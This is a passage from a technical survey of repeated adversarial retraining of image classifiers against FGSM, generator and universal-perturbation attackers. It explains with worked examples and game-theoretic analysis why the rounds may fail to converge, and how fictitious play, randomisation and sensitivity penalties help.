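*A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning* (Nguyen, Wang and Sinha, 2017) reports the most encouraging figures on MNIST when all earlier attack images are retained. Its attack learning network (ALN) is a generator that alters an image so that the classifier mislabels it. In a single attack, the ALN cut an MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.45% to 1.65%. The paper's defence learning network (DLN) tries to undo the attack before the image reaches the classifier, whose own parameters stay fixed.

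The DLN's loss has two parts:

$$\|x - D(x')\|_2 + H\big(y,\, C(D(x'))\big)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, D(x′) the cleaned one, x the original and C the classifier. The first part falls as the cleaned image gets closer to the original, and the second falls as the classifier becomes more confident of the correct label y. The training data also includes unaltered images, so the DLN learns to leave them unchanged.

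Nguyen and colleagues then ran five rounds on MNIST, using FGSM instead of the ALN to attack the DLN and classifier as a single network. They trained each new DLN on the attack images from all earlier rounds. For every set of attack images, they added another copy of the original training data to keep the attack images from dominating the training set.

Accuracy under a fresh attack rose in every round, from 0.7% at the start to 13.7%, 24.9%, 43.4%, 52.9% and 56.6%. In the paper's October 2017 version, it rose similarly, from 8% to 65%. Accuracy on stored images was again a poor guide to accuracy under a fresh attack. In a separate test with one round of training, the DLN and classifier labelled 88.5% of stored FGSM images correctly but only 13.75% of fresh ones.

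The last round added less than four points to accuracy, so the gains may have been levelling off. The researchers could not confirm this because they stopped once a round took more than 24 hours. The training set grows with every round, and on CIFAR-10 the method needed too much computation within two rounds.

The size of the perturbations is also in doubt. Nguyen and colleagues give FGSM's budget as 0.03 on a pixel scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.03 produces a Euclidean distance of 0.84, but they report average distances of about 14 to 15. Those distances correspond to a typical change per pixel of about half the pixel range, enough to make many digits unreadable. If the reported distances are right, a person might also misread some of the images that the classifier got wrong, and the 56.6% figure would be a poor measure of resistance to small perturbations.

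Nguyen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds shrink the set of images the classifier gets wrong, under an assumption they call good memory. This assumption requires each new DLN to handle every attack image that the last one handled, plus some new ones, without misclassifying any image that the classifier originally got right. The assumption failed in Hamm and Mehra's MNIST results, where the classifier lost almost all its resistance to the first attack within one round. Keeping old images in the training data makes good memory more likely but does not guarantee it.

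Repeated retraining did little to improve accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimises a very small perturbation for each image. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the altered images lie just across the boundary between two classes, so each one reveals only a tiny part of the region where the classifier is wrong. Covering the whole region this way would take a huge number of rounds.

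### Which differences between the experiments matter?

The table compares the experiments. The last column gives the error under a fresh attack, which for Nguyen and colleagues is 100% minus the accuracy.

| Experiment | Attacker and limit | Attack images in retraining | Attacker's start in each round | Rounds | Error under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamm and Mehra, MNIST | FGSM, 38/255 | Latest round | New gradients | 80 | 89.2% after round 1, 4.3% at the end (earlier version: 99.5%, 44.2%) |
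| Hamm and Mehra, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, about 6/255 to 10/255 | Latest round | New gradients | 40 | 53–57% after round 1, 34–60% at the end |
| Hayes and Danezis, CIFAR-10 | UAN, 10/255 | Latest round, as described | New UAN, starting point not stated | 20 | Down by 25%, then level |
| Dunn and colleagues, MNIST | Finetuned GAN, no limit | All rounds | Same pretrained generator | 30 | Over 80% early and late |
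| Nguyen and colleagues, MNIST | FGSM, stated as 0.03 | All rounds | New gradients | 5 | 99.3% at the start, 43.4% at the end |

Dunn and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both kept all old attack images, but the error stayed above 80% in one experiment and fell by more than half in the other, so keeping the images does not by itself determine the outcome. Stored images should at least help a classifier resist earlier attacks, but none of the experiments compares the same attacker with and without them.

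The perturbation budget probably matters more. The attacker with no limit did not become less effective over 30 rounds, while the classifier's error fell in most of the experiments with a limit. Even with a tight limit of 10/255, though, the UAN was still effective after 20 rounds.

The strength of the attacker may explain much of the rest. The two largest falls in error were against FGSM, which takes a single step and can easily fail when gradients are masked. In both experiments with a generator, the attacker kept most of its power. With only two such experiments, on different datasets and with different budgets, this evidence is suggestive at best.

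Whether to restart the attacker each round is the least explored of these choices, and nobody has compared restarting with continuing from the last successful generator. Dunn and colleagues reset their generator every time, which makes the rounds comparable but discards what the attacker has learned. A real attacker might continue instead, which could save time or could leave the generator close to the patterns the classifier has just learned to recognise.

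Some of the differences could also be due to chance. Hamm and Mehra describe their curve over 80 rounds as one trial, and no repeated runs with different random starts are reported for the other experiments. An error that swings from round to round is hard to judge from a single run, particularly when two versions of the same paper differ by 40 percentage points.

### Recent tests

The experiments with generators date from 2017 to 2019 and used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and convolutional networks typical of the time. No comparable test of a generator against a modern image classifier over many rounds seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether a large vision transformer would behave the same way.

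*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports the closest recent result, from 12 monthly rounds on the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The website is the attacker, and an automated solver is the classifier. Each month the website makes new adversarial images using an updated substitute for the solver. A vision-language model then relabels the attacked images, and the solver retrains on them. In some months, the new attack cut accuracy on attacked images to nearly zero before the solver retrained, so earlier retraining had given it little protection in those months, much as in the older experiments.

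*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also retrains in steps, but each step introduces a new kind of attack instead of a new version of the same attack.

Most other recent tests with many rounds are outside image classification, and their results are better for the defender. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained malware detectors for 15 rounds against a learned attacker. Afterwards, that attacker's white-box attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and those of a second attacker not used in training succeeded 16.3% of the time. In *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises network traffic, attack success fell in every round even though the generator trained from scratch each time. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) ran 100 rounds on a text classifier, whose accuracy under attack rose steadily to over 48%.

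These results may not carry over to images. Someone who alters malware has to keep the program working, which rules out most changes, whereas an attacker can shift any pixel of a photograph slightly without spoiling it. The malware study's learned attacker produced more varied training examples than a greedy attack that optimised each program separately, and the researchers credit this variety for the detectors' resistance to the attacker left out of their training. FGSM gives the defender only one perturbation per image in each round, so image classifiers could also benefit from retraining against a generator that produces many different ones.

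## Why can the rounds fail to settle on a robust classifier?

The rounds can fail to settle on a robust classifier even if every attack and every retraining works perfectly. Each attack targets the latest classifier, and each retraining counters the latest attack. Even after many rounds, the classifier may still be vulnerable to the next attack.

### Why whoever moves last looks strong

Hamm and Mehra describe the rounds as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The defender chooses the classifier's parameters u, and the attacker chooses an attack v. The defender tries to lower the resulting error, f(u, v), and the attacker tries to raise it.

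Their first two rounds on MNIST, at a budget of about 38/255, gave these error rates:

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier after round 1 | 1.5% | 89.2% |
| Classifier after round 2 | 84.1% | 1.7% |

Suppose these were the only two classifiers and attacks. The error would then depend heavily on who chooses first. If the attacker does, the defender picks the classifier trained on that attack, and the error is at most 1.7%. If the defender does, the attacker picks the attack that classifier wasn't trained on, and the error is at least 84.1%.

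A similar inequality holds in any such game. For any classifier u′ and any attack v′,

$$\min_u f(u,v') \;\le\; f(u',v') \;\le\; \max_v f(u',v)$$

The left half holds because the best classifier against v′ does at least as well as u′. The right half holds because the best attack on u′ does at least as much damage as v′. Since this is true for every pair, it is true for the attack that makes the left side largest and the classifier that makes the right side smallest:

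$$\max_v \min_u f(u,v) \;\le\; \min_u \max_v f(u,v)$$

In the table, the error is 1.7% when the attacker commits first (the left side, max-min) and 84.1% when the defender commits first (the right side, min-max).

The inequality explains why accuracy just after retraining differs so much from accuracy just after a fresh attack. The error is at most max-min after a perfect retraining and at least min-max after a perfect fresh attack. If the two values differ, the error must rise by at least that difference in every round. A low error just after retraining is therefore no evidence of robustness.

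Real attacks are not perfect, so a small jump does not prove robustness. After 80 rounds, the MNIST classifier made few errors under a fresh FGSM attack but many more on images from the first attack.

The rounds settle if they reach an equilibrium, a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. At an equilibrium, max-min and min-max are equal. The table has no equilibrium, because in each of its four cells one player would do better by switching. The rounds can fail to settle because no equilibrium exists, or because one exists and the two players keep failing to reach it.

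The zero-sum description is an approximation. Both players usually work with a loss such as cross-entropy, and an attacker can raise that loss by making the classifier more confident in a label that is already wrong, which adds no errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that training keeps its guarantees about classification error only if the attacker and the defender optimise different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

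### A weight that keeps changing sign

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that the rounds can miss an equilibrium that exists. Their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the products and returns the sign of the total. Feature i has an average of μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and the features vary independently within each class. Training minimises

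$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

The first part, called the hinge loss, is zero when the total is on the correct side by at least 1, and grows as the total falls further short of that margin. The second part penalises large weights.

A feature is non-robust if the size of its class mean is no larger than the budget ε. The attacker can then move the class average to zero or past it. The strongest attack shifts every feature by the full budget in the direction that hurts:

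$$\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

This shift is the same for every input in a class.

Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0.2 for class +1, and the attack can shift it by up to 0.5. Ordinary training gives the feature a positive weight, because high values indicate class +1. The table gives the mean for class +1, and the mean for class −1 is always its negative.

| Round | Weight before the attack | Shift | Mean after the attack | Weight after retraining |
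|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.5 | −0.3 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.5 | 0.7 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.5 | −0.3 | Negative |

Each retraining is correct for the data it uses. After the first attack, low values of the feature do indicate class +1. But that pattern comes from the attack, and the next attack reverses it. The second attack also makes the feature look more useful than it originally was, with a mean of 0.7 instead of 0.2.

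The proof covers any non-robust feature. After the first attack, the feature's average is negative in class +1 and positive in class −1, so a positive weight would push the total towards the wrong class on average. The hinge loss is convex, so variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss. Setting the weight to zero would therefore give an expected hinge loss at least as low and a smaller penalty, so the new weight must be zero or negative. In the example with one feature, it is strictly negative.

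The weights could shrink to zero as their signs flip, so the flips alone do not show that training never settles. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights change in each round by at least the combined size of the weights on non-robust features. The rounds can therefore settle only if those weights shrink to zero.

The non-convergence theorem gives conditions under which the weights do not disappear. The data must have one strong feature, which matches the label with a fixed probability, and many weak features with limited variance. The attack budget must be more than twice the mean of each weak feature, and the penalty on large weights must be strong enough. An attack with this budget always moves a weak feature's mean further from zero than it started, for example from 0.2 to −0.3. The attacked features therefore remain informative, and together they can outweigh the strong one.

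### The robust classifier that the rounds miss

The same game has an equilibrium in which the attacker moves each robust feature by the full budget, but moves each non-robust feature only far enough to bring its mean to zero. In the example, that is a shift of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The feature's average is then the same in both classes, and the best weight for it is zero. With zero weight, no other shift of that feature can raise the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change either. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features.

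The rounds miss this point because a full-budget attack always overshoots it. Even a classifier that starts there moves away, because the attack formula does not shift a feature with zero weight. The feature's mean is then 0.2 again, and the next retraining gives it a positive weight.

A defender can reach the robust classifier by putting the attack formula into the loss and minimising over the weights alone. This accounts for how the attack changes with the weights, whereas retraining in rounds treats the latest attack as fixed. Balcan and colleagues call the direct method optimal adversarial training and compare it with alternating training in two experiments.

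The first experiment used artificial data with about 2,000 features. One strong feature matched the label 70% of the time, and the others had a mean of 0.01. The attack budget was 0.02. The alternating method reached 100% accuracy on ordinary data and 0% under attack. The direct method reached 70% on both, which is what the strong feature alone can achieve.

The second trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on MNIST, with five gradient steps between attacks. At a budget of 64/255, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 80% with the direct method and 20% with the alternating one. The weights kept changing almost three times as much from round to round with the alternating method as with the direct one. At 96/255, accuracy under attack was about 50% with the direct method and 0% with the alternating one. At 128/255, it was 0% with both.

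### Does an equilibrium always exist?

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that no equilibrium exists in a similar game when neither player randomises. The attacker in this game receives a small penalty for either the share of images it alters or the average distance it moves them.

With that cost, the attacker alters an image only if it can push it across the boundary between the classes. Suppose the classifier labels everything to the right of a boundary +1. The attack moves nearby class +1 images to the left of the boundary and leaves distant ones unchanged. The strip just to the right of the boundary now holds only the class −1 images that were already there, which the classifier mislabels even without an attack. The defender's best response is to label that strip −1, which moves the boundary, so the old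 attack is no longer the best one. The same happens for any classifier, so no pairing of classifier and attack is stable.

This result differs from that of Balcan and colleagues because it includes a penalty for shifting features. At their equilibrium, the attacker shifts features that the classifier ignores and gains nothing from doing so. If the shifts carried any penalty, the attacker would stop making them. The feature in the example would return to a mean of 0.2 and the classifier would start using it again, so the equilibrium would no longer hold.

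Pinot and colleagues also point out that their game can have an equilibrium without the penalty on the attacker. Their example is two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. The attacker moves every point towards the boundary by the full budget, even when this changes no label, and the defender cannot improve on the original boundary. Pydi and Jog likewise prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that an equilibrium exists when the attacker is limited only by a budget.

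Whether the rounds settle also depends on the kind of defence. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) study a defender who leaves the classifier unchanged and adds their own perturbation to each input. They find an equilibrium between this defence and a single-step gradient attack, provided the decision boundary is flat near the data.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training will never give a perfect defence, and that no deterministic classifier is more robust than all others against every attack. A classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error may still exist without an equilibrium, but the attacker's best response to it would give the defender a reason to switch to another classifier.

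The theorem also assumes that any possible image could belong to either class. This describes photographs poorly, since people can still tell a cat from a truck after changes of 8/255. According to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021), an optimal deterministic classifier does exist if the classes are far enough apart. The theorem therefore does not prove that rounds on real images must go on forever.

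### Why a random choice of classifier can do better

A defender who keeps two classifiers and picks one at random for each image makes it harder for the attacker to respond. Meunier and colleagues show this with three points on a line. Half the data sit at 0 and belong to class −1. The other half are split evenly between −1 and 1 and belong to class +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1.

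One classifier gives the label +1 only to the left of −0.5, and the other only to the right of 0.5. Without an attack, each mislabels one outer point, for an error of 25%. Under attack, each has an error of 100%. Against the first classifier, the attacker moves the point at 0 to −1 and the point at −1 to 0, so the classifier mislabels both. It mislabels the point at 1 even without an attack.

Now the defender flips a coin for each input to choose between the two classifiers. Moving the point at 0 to the left fools only the first classifier, and moving it to the right fools only the second, so the attack on this half of the data works half the time. The attack on the outer points still always works, because both classifiers mislabel them once they are moved to 0. The total error is 25% + 50% = 75%.

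If the attacker always moved the central point to the right, the defender could use the first classifier every time and cut the error to 50%. The attacker can prevent this by also flipping a coin, to choose the direction. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy, so these random choices form an equilibrium.

The example compares only these two classifiers. A classifier that labelled every point +1 would misclassify only the central point, wherever the attacker moved it. Its error would be 50%, which is lower than the coin flip's. Randomising helps if the available classifiers have different weaknesses, but a single classifier outside that set may do better. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) analyses when a random mixture beats the classifiers it draws from, and when a deterministic classifier does as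 well as the mixture or better.

Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, max-min equals min-max when both players may randomise, so moving last gives no advantage. In Hamm and Mehra's two rounds, a defender who used the first retrained classifier 48% of the time and the second 52% would have an error of about 44% on either attack. The better of the two classifiers alone would have an error of 84.1% on its worse attack. An attacker could still build new images that fool both classifiers.

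In practice, the gains are uncertain. Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a second one trained on attack images made against the first. The mixture used the second classifier 20% of the time. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 55%, compared with 42% for the first classifier alone, while clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. But *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that recent work had found existing mixtures of this kind more vulnerable than their designers first claimed.

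Meunier and colleagues' mixtures improved on ordinary adversarial training by just over 1%, and training two networks took about four times as long. The gain was probably small because attacks often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network also fools the other. The attacker then does not need to guess which one the defender will use.

Most of this theory covers only two classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) extend it to three or more in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, and conclude that randomisation can be very important in that setting.

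### Do deep networks behave like the linear model?

Unlike a linear classifier, which can only change the weights on fixed features, a deep network can also learn new features when it retrains. Nobody has a formula for the strongest attack on a deep network. Balcan and colleagues also assume that each player finds the best possible response in every round, which neither PGD nor ordinary training guarantees.

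Hamm and Mehra's MNIST results allow a rough check of the sign-flipping account. If the first retraining had mainly reversed the weights on non-robust features, the second attack would push those features in the direction that the original classifier associates with the correct class, so it should cause few errors in that classifier.

| Budget | Original classifier, no attack | Original classifier, first attack | Original classifier, second attack |
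|---|---|---|---|
| About 13/255 | 2.6% | 44.6% | 7.3% |
| About 26/255 | 2.6% | 93.3% | 21.5% |
| About 38/255 | 2.6% | 98.3% | 56.6% |
| About 51/255 | 2.6% | 98.5% | 80.6% |

At the smallest budget, the error rates are close to what the linear model predicts. At the largest budget, the second attack fools the original classifier on most images, so the two attacks must have exploited many of the same weaknesses. Sign flipping can therefore explain at most part of what happened in this network.

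Later rounds also did more than repeat a simple cycle. The error under fresh attacks fell substantially over the 80 rounds, even if much of that progress held only against FGSM.

Some of the swings in an experiment may be training noise. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), which studies a learned eavesdropper and detector rather than image classifiers, describes two ways to check for this. One is to measure how each round's result correlates with the next. The correlation is strongly negative if high and low values alternate, and near zero if they vary independently. The other is to retrain one player several times against a fixed opponent. If those results vary as much as the results from round to round, the swings may not come from the contest between the two players. The many-round experiments on image classifiers report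 neither check.

### What if the classifier changes only slightly after each attack?

In Balcan and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the alternating method did worse when the classifier trained more between attacks. With one gradient step per attack, its accuracy under attack was similar to the direct method's. With two steps, its accuracy fell by 10%, and with three, by almost 20%.

In the linear model, the alternating and direct methods compute the same gradient for the first step after each attack. They differ only from the second step on, when the alternating method still uses the old attack and the direct method updates it. This makes the result for one step less surprising than Balcan and colleagues suggest.

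The paper's non-convergence proof therefore applies best to rounds in which the defender retrains fully on a fixed set of attack images. The paper calls the game with full best responses "adversarial training", but the proof does not show that standard adversarial training, which generates new attack images for every update, has to cycle.

### What if the defender keeps the old images?

The sign-flipping proof also assumes that the defender trains only on the newest attack images. Adding an equal number of ordinary images, as Hamm and Mehra did, does not stop the cycle in the one-feature example. After the first attack, the mean over both sets is (0.2 − 0.3)/2, or −0.05, so the weight still turns negative. After the second attack, the mean is (0.2 + 0.7)/2, or 0.45, so the weight turns positive again. With a smaller budget of 0.3, the combined mean after the first attack would be 0.05, and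 the weight would stay positive.

Keeping the attack images from every round prevents this failure to settle. The table shows the results at the original budget of 0.5 if each round adds as many attack images as there were ordinary ones.

| Round | Mean of new attack images, class +1 | Mean of all stored images, class +1 | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | – | 0.20 | Positive |
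| 1 | −0.3 | −0.05 | Negative |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.20 | Positive |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.075 | Positive |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | Zero |

Later attacks can still move the overall mean away from zero, but by less each time, because the defender averages them with more and more stored images. The weight therefore approaches zero, its value at the robust equilibrium. Game theorists call this way of responding to an opponent's whole history fictitious play.

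The averaging works well here because the attacker has only two useful moves, up and down, which cancel out. But an attack on a deep network can use a different combination of thousands of pixel changes in each round. Stored images protect the classifier against later attacks only if those attacks resemble the earlier ones.

### Can whole-image attacks run out of new errors?

Dunn and colleagues kept every attack image for 30 rounds, and more than 80% of their finetuned generator's images still fooled the classifier. The sign-flipping proof doesn't explain this well, because it assumes that the defender discards old attack images. The lack of an equilibrium doesn't explain it well either, because a robust classifier must exist in principle. If a classifier agreed with people about every recognisable image, the attacker would have nothing to find.

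Dunn and colleagues suggest that the generator is unlikely to run out of new kinds of error, which fits better. Whether it runs out depends on how many other errors a classifier corrects when it learns from one set. With a budget, every attack image lies close to a real one, and the defender can train the classifier to give the same label throughout that small neighbourhood. A whole-image generator can produce digits in shapes and styles that are far from every training image, so correcting one style may do little to correct errors in the next. The number of possible images cannot be the whole reason, because even a tightly limited attacker has a vast number to choose from. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to 17 to the power of 3,072 choices for each photograph.

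The same steady 80% could also come from forgetting, if each retraining reopened weaknesses that earlier ones had closed. The classifier's almost perfect fit to the stored images makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a classifier can memorise particular images without learning to handle new ones of the same kind. Testing the final classifier on new images from the first round's finetuned generator would help to separate the two explanations. If it labelled them wrongly, the attacker might be succeeding with old kinds of error; otherwise, the later successes would have to come from new ones.

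## Do other ways of training against a generator give more lasting gains?

A defender can change the plain rounds of retraining in at least three ways: keep every earlier attack, update the classifier and the generator together in small steps, or train the classifier against the attacker's expected next step. All three have done well in tests against new attacks of the kind used in training. But PGD-based training gives the highest accuracy under strong attacks. The best recent versions use generators to make extra training images and PGD to make the attacks.

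### Keeping every earlier attack

In the one-feature example, a defender who keeps the images from every round brings the overall mean for class +1 to zero by round 4. The attack does not change a feature whose weight is zero, so round 5 adds images with the original mean of 0.2, and the overall mean rises to 0.033.

From there, the sum of the means of all the stored sets cycles through 0.2, −0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The number of sets keeps growing, so after n rounds the overall mean is at most 0.6/(n + 1), which is about 0.006 after 97 rounds. When the mean is small, the best weight is proportional to it, so the weight also shrinks towards zero.

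In that example, only the defender takes past rounds into account. In full fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951, both players do:

$$\xi_n = \arg\max_{\xi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(f_i,\xi), \qquad f_n = \arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(f,\xi_i)$$

Here L(f, ξ) is the loss of classifier f on training images altered by the perturbation ξ, and ξ₀ is no perturbation. Each new perturbation maximizes the average loss of all the earlier classifiers, and each new classifier minimizes the average loss over all the earlier perturbations. After training, the defender picks a stored classifier at random for each decision.

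Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, adapted this algorithm to image classifiers. Storing a universal perturbation takes no more memory than storing one image, but storing every classifier soon becomes impractical. They therefore train a single classifier on the average of all the losses that the separate classifiers would have minimised:

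1. Train the classifier for several thousand steps on the original images and on copies altered by each stored perturbation.
2. Optimise a new universal perturbation against the current classifier, using gradient steps on random batches of 100 images.
3. Store the new perturbation and return to the first step.

The attacker adjusts the pixels of one perturbation directly, without a generator.

Averaging the losses gives old attacks more weight than new ones, because an early perturbation appears in more of the averages. Under the paper's formula, the original images make up 36% of the loss in the tenth iteration, the first perturbation 18%, and the ninth less than 1%. The classifier may therefore be slow to correct the weakness the attacker found most recently.

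Pérolat and colleagues compared fictitious play with ordinary training and PGD adversarial training, testing each classifier on a universal perturbation it had not trained on. They plot the accuracies as curves and compare the methods in words. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 16/255, fictitious play had the highest accuracy under attack, while ordinary training did badly and PGD training gave no robustness. Without an attack, fictitious play was slightly less accurate than ordinary training and more accurate than PGD training. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, fictitious play's accuracy under attack at 8/255 almost matched its accuracy on unaltered images. They also report better robustness on ImageNet at 24/255.

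The failure of PGD training is surprising, because a classifier that resists the worst perturbation for each image should also resist a universal one of the same size. Pérolat and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusually large budget. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) found that adversarial training works better against universal perturbations than against perturbations made for each image.

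Neither baseline shows how well plain rounds of retraining would have worked against the same attacker. The experiment did not include a version that kept only the latest perturbation, so it did not measure the benefit of storing the old ones.

### Updating both sides in small steps

Pérolat and colleagues ruled out training on a new universal perturbation for every batch because each one took too long to compute. Later methods save time by updating the previous perturbation instead. In universal adversarial training, as the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes it, each iteration takes one gradient step on the classifier and one on the perturbation. A version that needs less computation updates both at the same time.

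*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) trains a classifier using a separate perturbation for each class. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a universal attack lowered this classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. That is far better than Hayes and Danezis achieved with 20 rounds of retraining against their UAN at 10/255, but the comparison is loose because the networks and attacks differed. Training a UAN against the newer classifier would be a closer test.

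#### A generator as the attacker

The Generative Adversarial Trainer (GAT) updates its attacker, a generator, in small steps. In *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, Lee, Han and Lee (2017) feed the generator the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image, rather than the image itself. FGSM uses only the signs of this gradient, while the generator can learn a more complicated way to turn the gradient into a perturbation.

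Each iteration has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient Δ of the correct label's probability for a batch of images.
2. Update the generator once, to lower that probability without making the perturbation too large.
3. Compute gradients for another batch and generate perturbations from them.
4. Update the classifier once, giving equal weight to the ordinary and attacked versions of the images.

The generator's loss is

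$$L_G = F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

where the first term is the probability the classifier gives the correct label y, and c sets the cost of a large perturbation. Suppose the probability is 0.9 with no perturbation and c is 0.05. A perturbation with a squared length of 4 that cuts the probability to 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7, so the generator benefits from making it. If the same cut required a squared length of 10, the loss would be 1.0 and leaving the image alone would be better. There is no fixed budget, and images that are easy to fool can receive smaller perturbations than others.

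Lee and colleagues tested GAT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Classifiers trained with GAT were more robust than those trained on fast-gradient images, both when the attacker used the classifier's own gradients and when the adversarial images were made using another network. But all the test attacks took a single gradient step. They did not test the final classifier with PGD or a new generator, so their results do not show that the gains last against a stronger attacker.

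The generator may also have lagged well behind the classifier. Lee and colleagues reason that the generator will stay close to its best response if the classifier changes slowly, but they set the classifier's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 1,000 times the generator's.

GAT took three to four times as long as fast-gradient training. Fast-gradient training already needs an extra pass through the classifier to make its images, so GAT may have taken nearly as long as training with several steps of PGD.

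Researchers have since tried other generators in the attacker's role. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes attackers that take in the image alone or the image together with its gradient, and notes that perturbations from multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack variety. *The Power of Many* (2025) gives up joint training. The researchers first train the generator against a classifier whose parameters they reset at random at the start of every pass through the data, then freeze the generator and use its perturbations to train other classifiers. This removes the computation needed to make new attacks during training, but the generator can no longer adapt as these classifiers learn.

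#### A generator as a source of images

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) also trains a generator and a classifier together, but it uses PGD to make the attacks. The generator produces realistic images of each class, as in an ordinary GAN. Liu and Hsieh wanted these images because adversarial training made classifiers much more robust near training images than near test images.

The discriminator has two outputs, one for whether an image is real and one for its class. In each iteration, PGD perturbs the real images before the discriminator receives them. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones and to classify the perturbed real images. The generator learns to make images that look real and show the requested class. After this training, Liu and Hsieh keep the part of the discriminator that predicts classes and fine-tune it on real and generated images, applying PGD to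 both.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 29.6% with ordinary adversarial training to 36.4%. The table shows results for 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels.

| PGD budget | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| About 1.3/255 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| About 2.6/255 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| About 3.8/255 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

Rob-GAN was more accurate under attack than adversarial training at every budget, but mainly because it classified more clean images correctly. At the largest budget, accuracy under attack was about 42% of clean accuracy with either method. At the smallest, it was 78% for Rob-GAN and 91% for adversarial training. The generated images improved recognition in general but did not make the classifier better at keeping a correct label under attack.

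*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Diao and Hong, 2025) describes EB-JDAT, a method that adversarially trains one network to both classify and generate images. It uses an energy function, which gives lower values to more likely images. Training brings the energies of ordinary, adversarial and generated images closer together. Diao and Hong report that EB-JDAT had higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the leading adversarial training methods they compared it with. EB-JDAT also trains a generative model and a classifier jointly, but it has no separate generator trained to attack.

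### Anticipating the attacker's next step

In plain alternation, each update to the classifier treats the current attack as fixed. Hamm and Mehra argue that the update should allow for the attacker's reply. Let f(u, v) be the loss when the classifier has parameters u and the generator has parameters v. If the generator will take one gradient step of size σ to raise the loss, the chain rule adds a second term to the classifier's gradient:

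$$\frac{df}{du}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}+\sigma\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u\,\partial v}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}$$

The second term is itself the gradient of a squared length, so the defender can get the same effect by minimising

$$f_{\text{sens}}(u)=f(u,v)+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\right\|^2$$

The added term is the sensitivity penalty. It is large when a small change to the generator would raise the loss quickly.

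Suppose σ is 1 and the generator has a single parameter. One classifier has a loss of 0.30, which rises at a rate of 0.8 as the parameter changes. Another has a loss of 0.35, which rises at a rate of 0.2. Under plain alternation, training moves towards the first because its loss is lower. With the penalty, the first scores 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62 and the second 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so training moves towards the second, whose loss the attacker can raise less by adjusting the generator.

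The one-feature example shows why this can help the two sides settle. While the weight w is small, the loss is 1 − wm, where m is the mean of class +1 after the attack. The loss changes at a rate of −w as the attacker shifts the feature, so the sensitivity penalty is proportional to w² and acts like an extra penalty on large weights.

The table shows what happens if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1, starting from a weight of 0. Here the attacker shifts the feature gradually instead of jumping to the full budget. The calculation leaves out the ordinary penalty on large weights, which would have a similar effect.

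| Steps | Weight, plain | Mean, plain | Weight, with penalty | Mean, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| 45 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 60 | −0.08 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

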